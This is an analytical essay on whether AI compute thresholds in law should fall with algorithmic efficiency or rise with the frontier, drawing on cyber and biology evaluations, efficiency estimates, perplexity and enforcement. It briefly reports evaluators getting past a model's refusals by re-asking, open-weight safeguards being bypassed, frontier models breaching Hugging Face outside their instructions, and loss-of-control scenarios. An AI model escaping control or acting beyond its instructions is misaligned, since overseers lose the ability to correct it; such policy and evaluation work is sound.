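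UK AISI tested models on 70 short tasks that each require a particular skill, such as finding a weakness in a program. It also tested them on simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. In one simulation, "The Last Ones", attacking a corporate network takes 32 steps, which a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete.

| Result | Leading closed model | Open-weight model | Gap |
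|---|---|---|---|
| Similar success on the short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| Similar success on the short tasks, at a lower level | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| Similar progress through "The Last Ones" | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Completing "The Last Ones" at least once | Apparently Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | About 3 months |
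| Running code of the attacker's choice in a browser-engine test | Most capable models, in 20 of 41 cases on average | None: Kimi K3 managed 0 of 41 | Not yet closed in July 2026 |

The last two rows of the table draw on later tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that Kimi K3 completed the simulation in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven of ten for the most capable closed models. The April date is less certain because Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* doesn't name the simulation that GPT-5.5 completed. It reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of UK AISI's simulations and mentions an earlier advance by Mythos Preview.

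The date a model first succeeds can make a capability look more widespread than it is. Kimi K3 completed one full attack three months after the leaders but could not match their reliability, and in the browser-engine test it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, training on the outputs of a stronger model, may explain the difference. If so, the leaders could somewhat lengthen the delay before others catch up by making their models' outputs harder to copy.

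The spread of these skills still matters. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and UK AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. One long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. But nobody was defending the simulated networks, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The tests show that a capable open-weight model can attack a small, weakly defended network once it has initial access, but not that it could defeat a well-run company's security team.

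Cyber is also where defence has the best chance of keeping up. Once a software company fixes a flaw and its customers install the update, an attacker can no longer use that flaw against them, however many people have a model that can exploit it. The leading developers' better models can find many such flaws first. The danger therefore depends partly on how far the attacker's model is behind the frontier, which is a reasonable argument for a rising threshold. The argument is weakest for organisations that rarely update their systems. An old hospital network or water plant may still be vulnerable to a model two years behind.

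### Biological weapons

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether AI helps beginners with practical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Between June and August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

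Hong and colleagues assigned the participants at random. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet but not AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Nobody received written procedures, and the judges did not know which group each participant was in.

The trial's main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the trial found no significant benefit. But the result is imprecise because so few people in either group succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut a beginner's chance of completing the sequence by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

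Other results were somewhat more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks, compared with 55% of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, they combined the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4-fold. This estimate is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, and its range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes no benefit.

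The result contrasts with models' scores on written tests. UK AISI's trends report finds that models now outperform experts with doctorates by up to 60% on open-ended biology and chemistry questions and on solving laboratory problems. In the trial, however, the models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and unsuitable materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Better models may make fewer such errors, but they will not necessarily give a beginner the manual skill that laboratory work requires.

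Anyone can now download models with roughly the general capability of those in the trial. In Epoch AI's index, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, above o3, which was among the best models when the trial began. If the trial's findings are correct, the spread of such models has probably not made beginners much more dangerous so far. This is modest evidence against the fear that earlier frontier models are already enough for a novice to make a weapon. The trial provides little evidence about the stronger models of late 2026 or about help for people who already have laboratory training.

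If a later model does give serious help, biology may be the hazard where diffusion is hardest to undo. A software company can send out a fix within days, but there is no comparably quick way to make people immune to a new virus. Filters on the model will not protect people for long either. In its evaluation of GLM-5.2, CAISI found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than comparable American models, and that users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.

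Society could still make weapons harder to build without controlling models. Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening DNA orders, which would work regardless of who trained the model or how much compute they used. But if screening is incomplete, a biological capability could stay dangerous as long as any model has it, so the case for a falling threshold is stronger for biological capabilities than for cyberattacks.

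A falling threshold would still miss some biological tools. Heim and Koessler put the training compute of specialised biological models at roughly a hundredth of that of general-purpose models. According to Pilz and colleagues, AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, used only about 10^20 FLOP. A threshold that started at 10^26 FLOP and fell threefold a year would take more than twelve years to reach that level, and would by then cover a great many harmless models.

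### Loss of control and automated AI research

Toner's argument for adaptation excludes loss of control, in which an AI system pursues its own goals and people cannot stop it. Societies have often adapted to criminals using new tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than people.

The danger may depend on absolute capability. Suppose any model above a certain level, if trained by ordinary methods, would escape human control. Pilz and colleagues point out that a leading company might recognise this and refuse to deploy its model, but better efficiency would let more developers build one until somebody deployed it. The leaders could not safely use similar models for defence, since those would be hard to control too. A joint pause would also become harder to maintain as more developers reached the same level. On these assumptions, the capability would stay dangerous, and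 a rising threshold would stop covering it just as less careful developers acquired it.

The danger may instead depend on how close a model is to the frontier. A rogue model would have to evade or overpower whatever people use against it. If the leading developers learn to control their own models, people could use those models against a rogue model that is a year behind, much as they use modern security software against old computer viruses. A rogue model would then be most dangerous when no stronger, reliable model existed to contain it, so duties on the leading developers would cover most of the risk.

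These two cases differ in whether control methods keep working as models improve, which nobody knows. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, which shows that frontier models can act outside their instructions, but not whether an open-weight model with similar skills would be easier to contain a few months later.

Bernardi and colleagues also consider a slower loss of control, in which people leave more and more decisions to AI. This danger seems to depend less on either kind of capability than on how widely people use a model and how much they trust it. A popular system well behind the frontier could contribute more to it than a more capable one that few people use, so a compute threshold is a poor way to identify the models that pose this danger, whether the threshold falls with efficiency or rises with the frontier.

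The danger of automated AI research, in which models do the work of improving AI, depends more clearly on a developer's position relative to its rivals. A company needs chips to run many copies of an automated researcher and test their ideas. The leaders have the most chips, and Pilz and colleagues note that automated workers could help them improve efficiency further and extend their lead. If the main worry is that one company will get far ahead of everyone else, the capability becomes less worrying once its rivals have it too. This is a good argument for keeping the strictest duties on the largest developers.

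Automated research would still be risky after it spread to many developers, however. Barnett found that about half of a set of past innovations needed little compute, which suggests that small developers with automated researchers could also discover better training methods. If they published these methods, efficiency would improve faster, and every other dangerous capability would reach more people sooner.

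### Whether a few months are enough

People are exposed to a new danger for roughly the time it takes to build defences minus the length of the buffer. The table gives illustrative times for three cases, assuming defenders start work on the day a capability first appears.

| Time needed to build defences | Exposure with a 4-month buffer | Exposure with an 8-month buffer | Exposure with a 12-month buffer |
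|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 months | None | None |
| 24 months | 20 months | 16 months | 12 months |
| No adequate defence | Permanent, from month 4 | Permanent, from month 8 | Permanent, from month 12 |

A few more months matter most when defenders are almost ready. That could be true of well-maintained software, where companies can find flaws with the newest models and send out fixes quickly. In June 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported a UK AISI official's warning that open models might soon have cyber skills similar to those of Mythos. The warning proved partly right the following month, with Kimi K3. Organisations that began improving their security in April would have had about three months before the first open-weight model completed the simulated attack, and longer to prepare for the harder skills it lacked.

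Many of Toner's other measures probably belong in the second row. Retraining power company staff and setting up disease monitoring take longer than four months in most countries, and so does developing a vaccine that works against many viruses. Tripling the buffer would still leave a year of exposure. Delaying the spread of a capability would help against these dangers, but governments would gain more by preparing before it appears.

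The third row is the strongest case for a falling threshold, but also the case where a notice or a test achieves least. If no defence will ever be adequate, a delay helps only if people use it to find a way to prevent anyone from building or using the capability at all. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare ways of restricting such capabilities in advance, including moratoria on particular areas of research.

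A legislator who wants to relax duties on older capabilities should therefore ask whether the relevant defences exist, not just whether enough time has passed. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring a society's resilience by defining the shock it must withstand and the capacities it would need, then designing indicators for them. Such measurements could one day supply an estimate of c in the formula above, but they would have to be made quickly. If a dangerous capability appeared just after one of California's yearly reviews and spread at the average pace Epoch AI reports, it would reach open-weight models about eight months before the next review.

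## Whether anyone can measure how far the threshold should move

Each rule requires a number that is hard to obtain. The formula for a falling threshold uses the yearly efficiency factor, g, and published estimates of it differ by more than a factor of ten. A rising threshold depends on the size of the largest training run, which companies rarely disclose. Both rules also depend on training compute still being a fair guide to what a model can do, and newer training methods have made it less reliable.

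### Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year

Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much compute developers needed in different years to reach a chosen level of performance. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Matching AlexNet, an influential image classifier, took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months. But the measured rate depends on the chosen level, and according to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), it can vary about tenfold. An old design can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes better methods look less important.

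The threefold rate in the earlier examples comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and others, which uses more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text in two standard collections halved every eight or nine months, a 2.5- to 2.8-fold fall each year. The estimate covers only pre-training, and the data end before reasoning models appeared. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar figures: a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of about threefold based on the falling price of open models.

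Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured general capability instead. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). To find k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA, because models in the same generation share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

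The result is very sensitive to k, because if extra compute adds little capability, better methods must explain more of the progress. LLaMA 2 implies a fourfold yearly gain and LLaMA 3.1 a twentyfold one, and Ho and colleagues don't know why they differ so much. Their full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

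MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly later developers can match an earlier model with less training compute. For each benchmark score, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that score with less training compute than any before them. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on an average with subjective weights.

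| Estimate | What it measured | Yearly gain | Threshold after three years, starting from 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training compute needed to predict text equally well | About 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute needed for the same general capability | About 6 (range 1 to 50) | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| MIRI, median | Least training compute that reached the same benchmark score | 16 | 2.4 × 10^22 |
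| MIRI, weighted average | The same | About 60 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

If efficiency improves threefold a year, the threshold after three years is about 150 times as high as if it improves 16-fold a year. The higher threshold would cover start-ups, and the lower one would also cover some hobbyists. Ho and colleagues give an even wider range for the yearly improvement. At a factor of 1, meaning no improvement, the threshold never moves, and at a factor of 50 it falls to 8 × 10^20 FLOP after three years.

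MIRI's question is the most relevant to a falling threshold, but MIRI has little data to answer it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports yearly rates ranging from about twofold at one score to about 30,000-fold at the score just below it. The twofold rate is based on two models released five weeks apart and has no weight in the average.

One commenter objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 used a lot of compute for what they could do, which made later models look too efficient. Without them, the average fell to 44-fold, but the median stayed at 16-fold. Closed models with no good compute estimate are a harder problem. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level first and may have used less compute, so including it could have made the trend at that level less steep. Developers may also have tuned later models to the benchmarks. MIRI's overall forecast for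 the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80% chance of between 2-fold and 200-fold. The commenter expected roughly a 13-fold fall over a year at one high score, but warned that this measure exaggerates real progress.

A rate of three therefore looks too low for a law concerned with catching up, but the evidence doesn't show whether the right figure is nearer 6 or 20. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates nearly tenfold. It also says that most of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms. In that case, how fast a capability spreads would depend partly on who has the data, and a single g for all developers would be a poor approximation.

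A regulator could avoid forecasting g by checking each year which model with the capability in question used the least training compute, and setting the threshold just below that amount. This needs a reliable test for the capability and an honestly reported compute figure. The threshold would also always be late, since the regulator could respond to a model only after it existed.

### Gains that depend on the size of the run

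A single rate also assumes that better methods help small and large training runs equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with old and new methods. Most improvements since 2017 saved about the same proportion of compute at every size they tried. But switching from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers saved a larger proportion when the accuracy target was harder. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach an easy level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

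Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the larger runs of 2023, at about 10^22 FLOP. At that scale, the improvements since 2012 that they could account for together give an efficiency gain of about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. In very small runs, the total gain is under 100-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year. They conclude that companies with large computing budgets have gained more from new methods than small developers have.

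This matters for a falling threshold because the relevant saving is the one for the capability the law is meant to cover. If f(C) is the factor by which new methods reduce the compute for a capability that used to take C, the threshold should be:

T = T0 / f(T0)

Suppose new methods cut the compute needed for one capability tenfold, from 10^28 FLOP to 10^27, but cut the compute for another only threefold, from 10^26 to about 3.3 × 10^25. A regulator who measures progress at the frontier will lower a threshold of 10^26 tenfold, to 10^25. The law will then cover models trained with the new methods on between 10^25 and 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which are weaker than the models it was written for.

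Even one company can get different rates of efficiency improvement from its own models, depending on the size of the training run it uses for the comparison. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, efficiency has improved 3.3-fold. But if the company tries the new methods on a run of only 10^25, it may find that the old ones would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain. Over three years, the first rate would lower a threshold of 10^26 to 2.7 × 10^24, and the second would lower it to 6.4 × 10^24.

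The measured rate of progress also depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the same series of ever larger modern models improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs but has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers. A legislator who wants to keep covering the capabilities of 2025 should therefore measure progress from the methods of 2025. A long-run average that starts in 2012 includes the gain from transformers, which were already in general use when the threshold was set.

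How much this matters for actual laws is uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and its training run used many orders of magnitude less compute than any legal threshold. Gains may differ much less between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. The experiments also leave out small developers' ability to copy from larger existing models, which could instead make a frontier rate too slow for them.

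The finding also qualifies Barnett's conclusion that a cap on training compute would do little to slow new methods. Researchers may need few chips to invent a method, but if it helps only in large runs, they would benefit little from it under a cap and might not notice that it works.

### The largest run and the best model

A rising threshold avoids the dispute over g, but a regulator has to know how much compute the largest run used, which can be hard to establish, as with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) assumes for illustration that the model's pre-training cost about $200 million. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, that would buy almost 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Yet GPT-4.5 was not one of the two models that Epoch AI listed above 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025. A regulator could order the companies it supervises to report the figure, but it has no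 such power over a developer that operates only abroad.

Even an accurate figure for the largest training run may come from an unusual model. On the published estimates for 2025, including xAI's Grok models more than triples a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run, from 1.5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A rule based on the third-largest developer's biggest run would be steadier, but the regulator would then need reliable figures from at least three companies.

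The largest training run also does not necessarily produce the most capable model. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was the better model and came out later the same year. Each earlier generation of GPT used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training to continue that pattern.

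Epoch AI attributes the reversal to reinforcement learning. New techniques for teaching models to reason made the later stages of training so productive that a developer could cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training could replace $200 million of pre-training. OpenAI could have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time, data and experiments than competition allowed.

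A strict rising threshold, set at a third of Grok 4's training compute, would have missed GPT-5. It would have been about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, while a speculative estimate puts GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25. Even a threshold at a tenth of Grok 4's compute would have been only slightly below that estimate. GPT-5 was not an isolated case. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest runs grew about fivefold a year, or 56-fold over the whole period. A threshold that started at a tenth of GPT-4's compute and rose at that rate would have ended at more than five times GPT-4's compute, above most of the best models.

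Epoch AI expected the gap to close because developers were increasing the compute for reinforcement learning so quickly that it would soon rival pre-training, and further gains would then require larger runs. It thought GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. If so, the GPT-5 case was a temporary failure, but it happened when a rising threshold should have been identifying models with new capabilities.

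### Capability that the FLOP count misses

Reinforcement learning weakens a rising threshold more than a falling one. It lets a leading company build the best model with a fairly modest run while a less successful rival's large run pushes the threshold up. It also weakens a falling threshold, because a sudden tenfold saving equals about two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. But regulators can lower the threshold to match once they notice the saving, and a law that includes later training will count more of the compute as developers expand that stage.

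Inference compute, by contrast, is a bigger problem for a falling threshold than for a rising one. A user can let a model reason for longer or make many attempts without changing its training compute, so a small model below the threshold may solve problems that normally require a larger one. The cost limits everyday use, but someone planning a catastrophe might need only one success and be willing to pay for it. A regulator who wants to cover every model with a dangerous capability would have to guess how much users might spend. A rising threshold exempts most small models anyway, so the problem arises mainly when a leading developer builds a model like o1 that relies on longer reasoning.

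Distillation is probably the greatest difficulty for a falling threshold. The compute needed for a capability can drop sharply for developers who have access to a better model and can copy from it. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because the final training run doesn't reflect all the compute behind them. MIRI's estimate includes the benefit of copying, which probably explains part of the gap between the two estimates. A rising threshold still covers the company that built the original model, and its supporters have already accepted that followers will be exempt.

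Legislators could count some of the missing compute, but nobody has settled how much. Epoch AI asks whether the total for a small model should include the compute used to train the larger model that generated its data. Suppose a developer uses 10^24 FLOP to train a model that learns from one trained with 10^26. The model is far below California's threshold if the law counts only the developer's own run, but the developer is covered if the law also counts the larger model, which brings the total to 1.01 × 10^26. Counting both would treat a start-up that copied from a free open-weight model much like the laboratory that built that model, and the start-up might not know the figure it had to report.

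### Obsolescence and the reward for using less compute

Difficulties like these led Hooker (2024) to question compute thresholds altogether. According to Heim and Koessler, she doubts that training compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. They reply that she misdescribes some existing laws and expects too much of thresholds, which only have to select models for closer examination. They also expect any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, giving regulators time to adjust.

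The first part of the reply is convincing. A filter can be useful even if it often picks harmless models, as long as the next step is a test and not a ban. The second part has held up less well. Developers adopted reasoning techniques within about a year, which is a short time for a legislature. The tenfold saving from these techniques is still within the five- to twentyfold range that Heim and Koessler cited for improvements after pre-training, and their suggested safety margin would roughly have covered it. They also hoped that a standard basket of benchmarks might one day make effective compute as familiar a measure as GDP per person. Ho and colleagues have since built something like that basket, but their estimate of yearly progress still ranges from 1 to 50.

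Dean Ball makes a different objection in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, 2024). Size tests in other industries measure things that firms want more of. American banking law, for example, is stricter for banks with more capital, and banks generally want to grow. Compute is a cost, so AI developers already want to use less of it, and a threshold gives them another reason to. He points out that the AI company Cohere matched the original GPT-4 within a year using about an eighteenth of the parameters, and that Sakana AI improved on existing open models by merging them, which took very little computation.

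The extra incentive is probably small for the leading developers. If compliance costs $1 million and a run costs $70 million, a company would lose far more by weakening its best model than it would save. The incentive is stronger for a developer just above the threshold, who would lose little by trimming the run slightly. More worryingly, a threshold encourages developers to use methods that the compute count misses, such as merging and distillation, which makes training compute a worse guide to capability. This is a bigger problem for a falling threshold, because each saving in compute means the threshold must be lowered again, which brings more developers of harmless models under the rules.

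Ball doubts the value of a rising threshold for another reason. It would cover only the largest companies, which in his view already take safety seriously and test their models. That described voluntary practice reasonably well in 2024, but the argument is weaker after the incidents of 2026, in which leading companies' own tests led to real break-ins.

### Perplexity as another yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that doesn't depend on FLOP. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

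L = −(1/N) × (ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN)

A lower score is better. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and a score of 0.76 means about 47%.

OpenAI reports a perplexity score of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Below 0.8, its models became much better at cybersecurity and mathematics, and one at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further major capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can monitor their models better. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he gave no first limit or date.

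A fixed perplexity limit is an attractive way to implement a falling threshold because nobody would have to estimate g. A developer with better pre-training methods gets a better score from the same compute, so the limit would automatically catch efficiency gains that a fixed FLOP threshold misses. A rising threshold could work in a similar way, by following the best published score instead of the largest run.

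But perplexity leaves out reasoning, as OpenAI acknowledges, and this is a serious omission. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his newsletter, thezvi, that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that GPT-4.5 scores about the same as GPT-5.5. By this measure GPT-4.5 would apparently rank above GPT-5, which is the same error that a FLOP count produces. Mowshowitz also doubts how much the score explains, because many other things were improving while mathematical ability rose and perplexity fell.

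Comparing companies is also difficult. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that the test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which other developers normally can't see. Models also divide text into tokens differently, and long tokens are harder to predict than short ones. Microsoft could report a directly comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because OpenAI let it use the test and both companies divide text the same way. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested measuring the error per byte of text instead. That would correct for differences in tokens, but companies would still need a common test.

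The scale is hard to interpret. No model can predict text perfectly, and OpenAI doesn't know how low the score can go. As models approach that limit, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in ability, so a regulator could not assume that every step of 0.05 represents the same gain. A developer can also calculate FLOP before training, but would learn its final score only afterward.

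Perplexity therefore seems most useful as an extra warning sign among a few leading companies that agree on a test and let outsiders check the results. It would be less reliable for the small developers that a falling threshold is meant to reach. OpenAI says code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. A model trained mostly on biology could likewise score badly on software code and still be dangerous.

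## Whether rules can be enforced on many small developers

A falling threshold brings more developers under the law each year, but this protects people only if regulators can find those developers and make them comply. The largest AI companies are easy to find because they announce their models, use enormous data centres and want to sell to the public. A group training a much smaller model may do none of these things.

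### What makes a training run visible

*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) repeats four reasons from earlier research why governments can regulate computation: it is detectable, suppliers can refuse to provide it, it can be measured, and few companies make the chips. A regulator can therefore look for large buildings that use a lot of power, ask cloud companies who rents their chips, or ask chip makers who buys them.

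All of these signs get weaker as the run gets smaller. The table assumes that an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations per second and draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling. The rate of operations is implied by MIRI's estimate that 16 H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in a week.

| Training compute | H100s needed for a 100-day run | Power | What an outsider might notice |
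|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | About 11,600 | 16 megawatts | A large building, a major chip order or cloud contract |
| 10^25 FLOP | About 1,160 | 1.6 megawatts | A small data centre, still a large order |
| 10^24 FLOP | About 116 | 160 kilowatts | A server room, an order of ordinary business size |
| 10^23 FLOP | About 12 | 16 kilowatts | A cabinet or two of servers |
| 10^22 FLOP | About 1 | 1.4 kilowatts | As much power as an electric heater |

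Buildings and power use are the first evidence to stop being useful as training runs get smaller, probably somewhere below 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives the power of xAI's Colossus data centre as 350 megawatts, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would need less than a twentieth of that power. Even at 10^26 FLOP, buildings and power use show only that the hardware exists. A satellite image can't show whether the chips are training one large model, training many small ones or answering customers' questions.

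Records of sales and rentals remain useful for somewhat smaller runs. But the world had the equivalent of about 15.7 million H100s in December 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), and a run of 10^24 FLOP would use fewer than one in 100,000 of them. If efficiency triples every year and the threshold falls to match, a threshold that starts at 10^26 FLOP will reach 10^24 in a little over four years.

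Rahman (2026) argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that nobody can hide a frontier data centre, but that avoiding detection becomes much cheaper as the threshold falls.

Most small developers don't want to hide. Start-ups need customers and university groups publish papers, so a regulator could find many of them through their products or publications. A reporting law could therefore work reasonably well. However, supporters of a falling threshold fear malicious developers, who have the most reason to stay quiet.

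### Training spread over many sites

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, separate two developments that people often confuse. Distributed training spreads one developer's run over several computing clusters, while decentralised training pools hardware from a community of contributors.

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that decentralized training is difficult because chips normally have to exchange updates several times a second. Large companies have a reason to try it anyway, since few places can supply enough electricity for the biggest runs. Epoch AI describes a possible 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Such a run would pose little difficulty for a regulator, because each site would still be one of the largest data centres in the world.

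Decentralised training is a more serious problem for a low threshold. To reduce communication, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. In one experiment, up to 500 steps between exchanges did little harm to the model. The method wastes some computation, and more as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI estimates that a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as one in a single data centre.

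By the end of 2025, the largest decentralised runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used for the largest models. But their compute had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest runs overall. If those rates continued, a decentralised run would reach a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about 20 months. It would take about 15 months if the threshold fell threefold a year, and just over three years if the threshold were kept at a tenth of the largest run.

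Growth this fast may not last, because it depends on people supplying more chips. Epoch AI uses two earlier networks to estimate how large decentralised runs could get. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers for research on proteins, could at its peak have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a data centre capable of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. From this range, Epoch AI concludes that the fast growth could continue for three to six years but that decentralised runs are unlikely to match the largest ones this decade.

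A network that depends on volunteers has to recruit them in public, so a regulator would probably know about it. Deciding whom to hold responsible is harder. Companies such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research organise today's projects, and a court could order them to comply. If a project had no organiser, regulators would face what *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the "no off-switch problem". The paper also warns that if distributed training methods keep improving, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

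### Foreign developers and models already released

A government can enforce rules on a foreign company that sells in its market, because it can fine the company or bar it from selling there. It has much less power over a foreign group that only publishes its model weights. Lowering the threshold would extend the law to such groups without giving officials any new way to enforce it against them. For example, a Californian threshold of 10^24 would cover DeepSeek-V3.2, but an uncooperative developer in China would have little reason to send California a safety plan.

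Open-weight models that trail the frontier by a few months also let people skip the large training run. Someone who downloads one and trains it further may need so little compute that no plausible threshold would apply. Epoch AI expects that decentralised networks could add larger open-weight models to those already available.

A lower threshold would therefore mainly burden small domestic developers who intend to obey the law. This is a reason to keep their duties light, but also to doubt how much those duties would protect anyone from developers abroad.

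### American limits on supercomputer exports

The closest historical case is American controls on supercomputer exports, which also used a threshold that officials had to keep revising. Companies needed a licence to sell machines above a certain speed to some countries, because those countries' governments might use them to design weapons or break codes. Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), whereas a training threshold is based on the total number of operations used to train a model.

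Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study for the US government, set out when such a limit makes sense. There must be important military problems that require a fast computer, hostile countries able to work on them, and a practical way to control the machines. In symbols, a sensible limit T satisfies:

L(t) < T(t) < U(t)

L is the speed of the fastest machine that is too common to control, or of the fastest one that hostile countries already have, whichever is higher. U is the lowest speed above L that a military use requires. A limit below L can't be enforced, and a limit above U lets hostile countries buy machines fast enough for that use.

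Whether officials could control a machine depended on factors such as its size and price, how many the makers sold and how easily a buyer could upgrade it. Goodman and colleagues put L at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and more than 16,000 before 2000. One group of military research uses began at around 7,000 MTOPS. Another group began at about 10,000 and included battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles.

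In 1995, a limit between 5,000 and 7,000 satisfied the formula, but the forecast implied that the uncontrollable level would soon pass the speeds that both groups of uses required. The two bounds were converging because ordinary computers were getting faster, while better software and algorithms reduced the speed needed for a given military task. The second trend is the equivalent of algorithmic efficiency in AI. Only new and more demanding military uses could keep a gap between the bounds.

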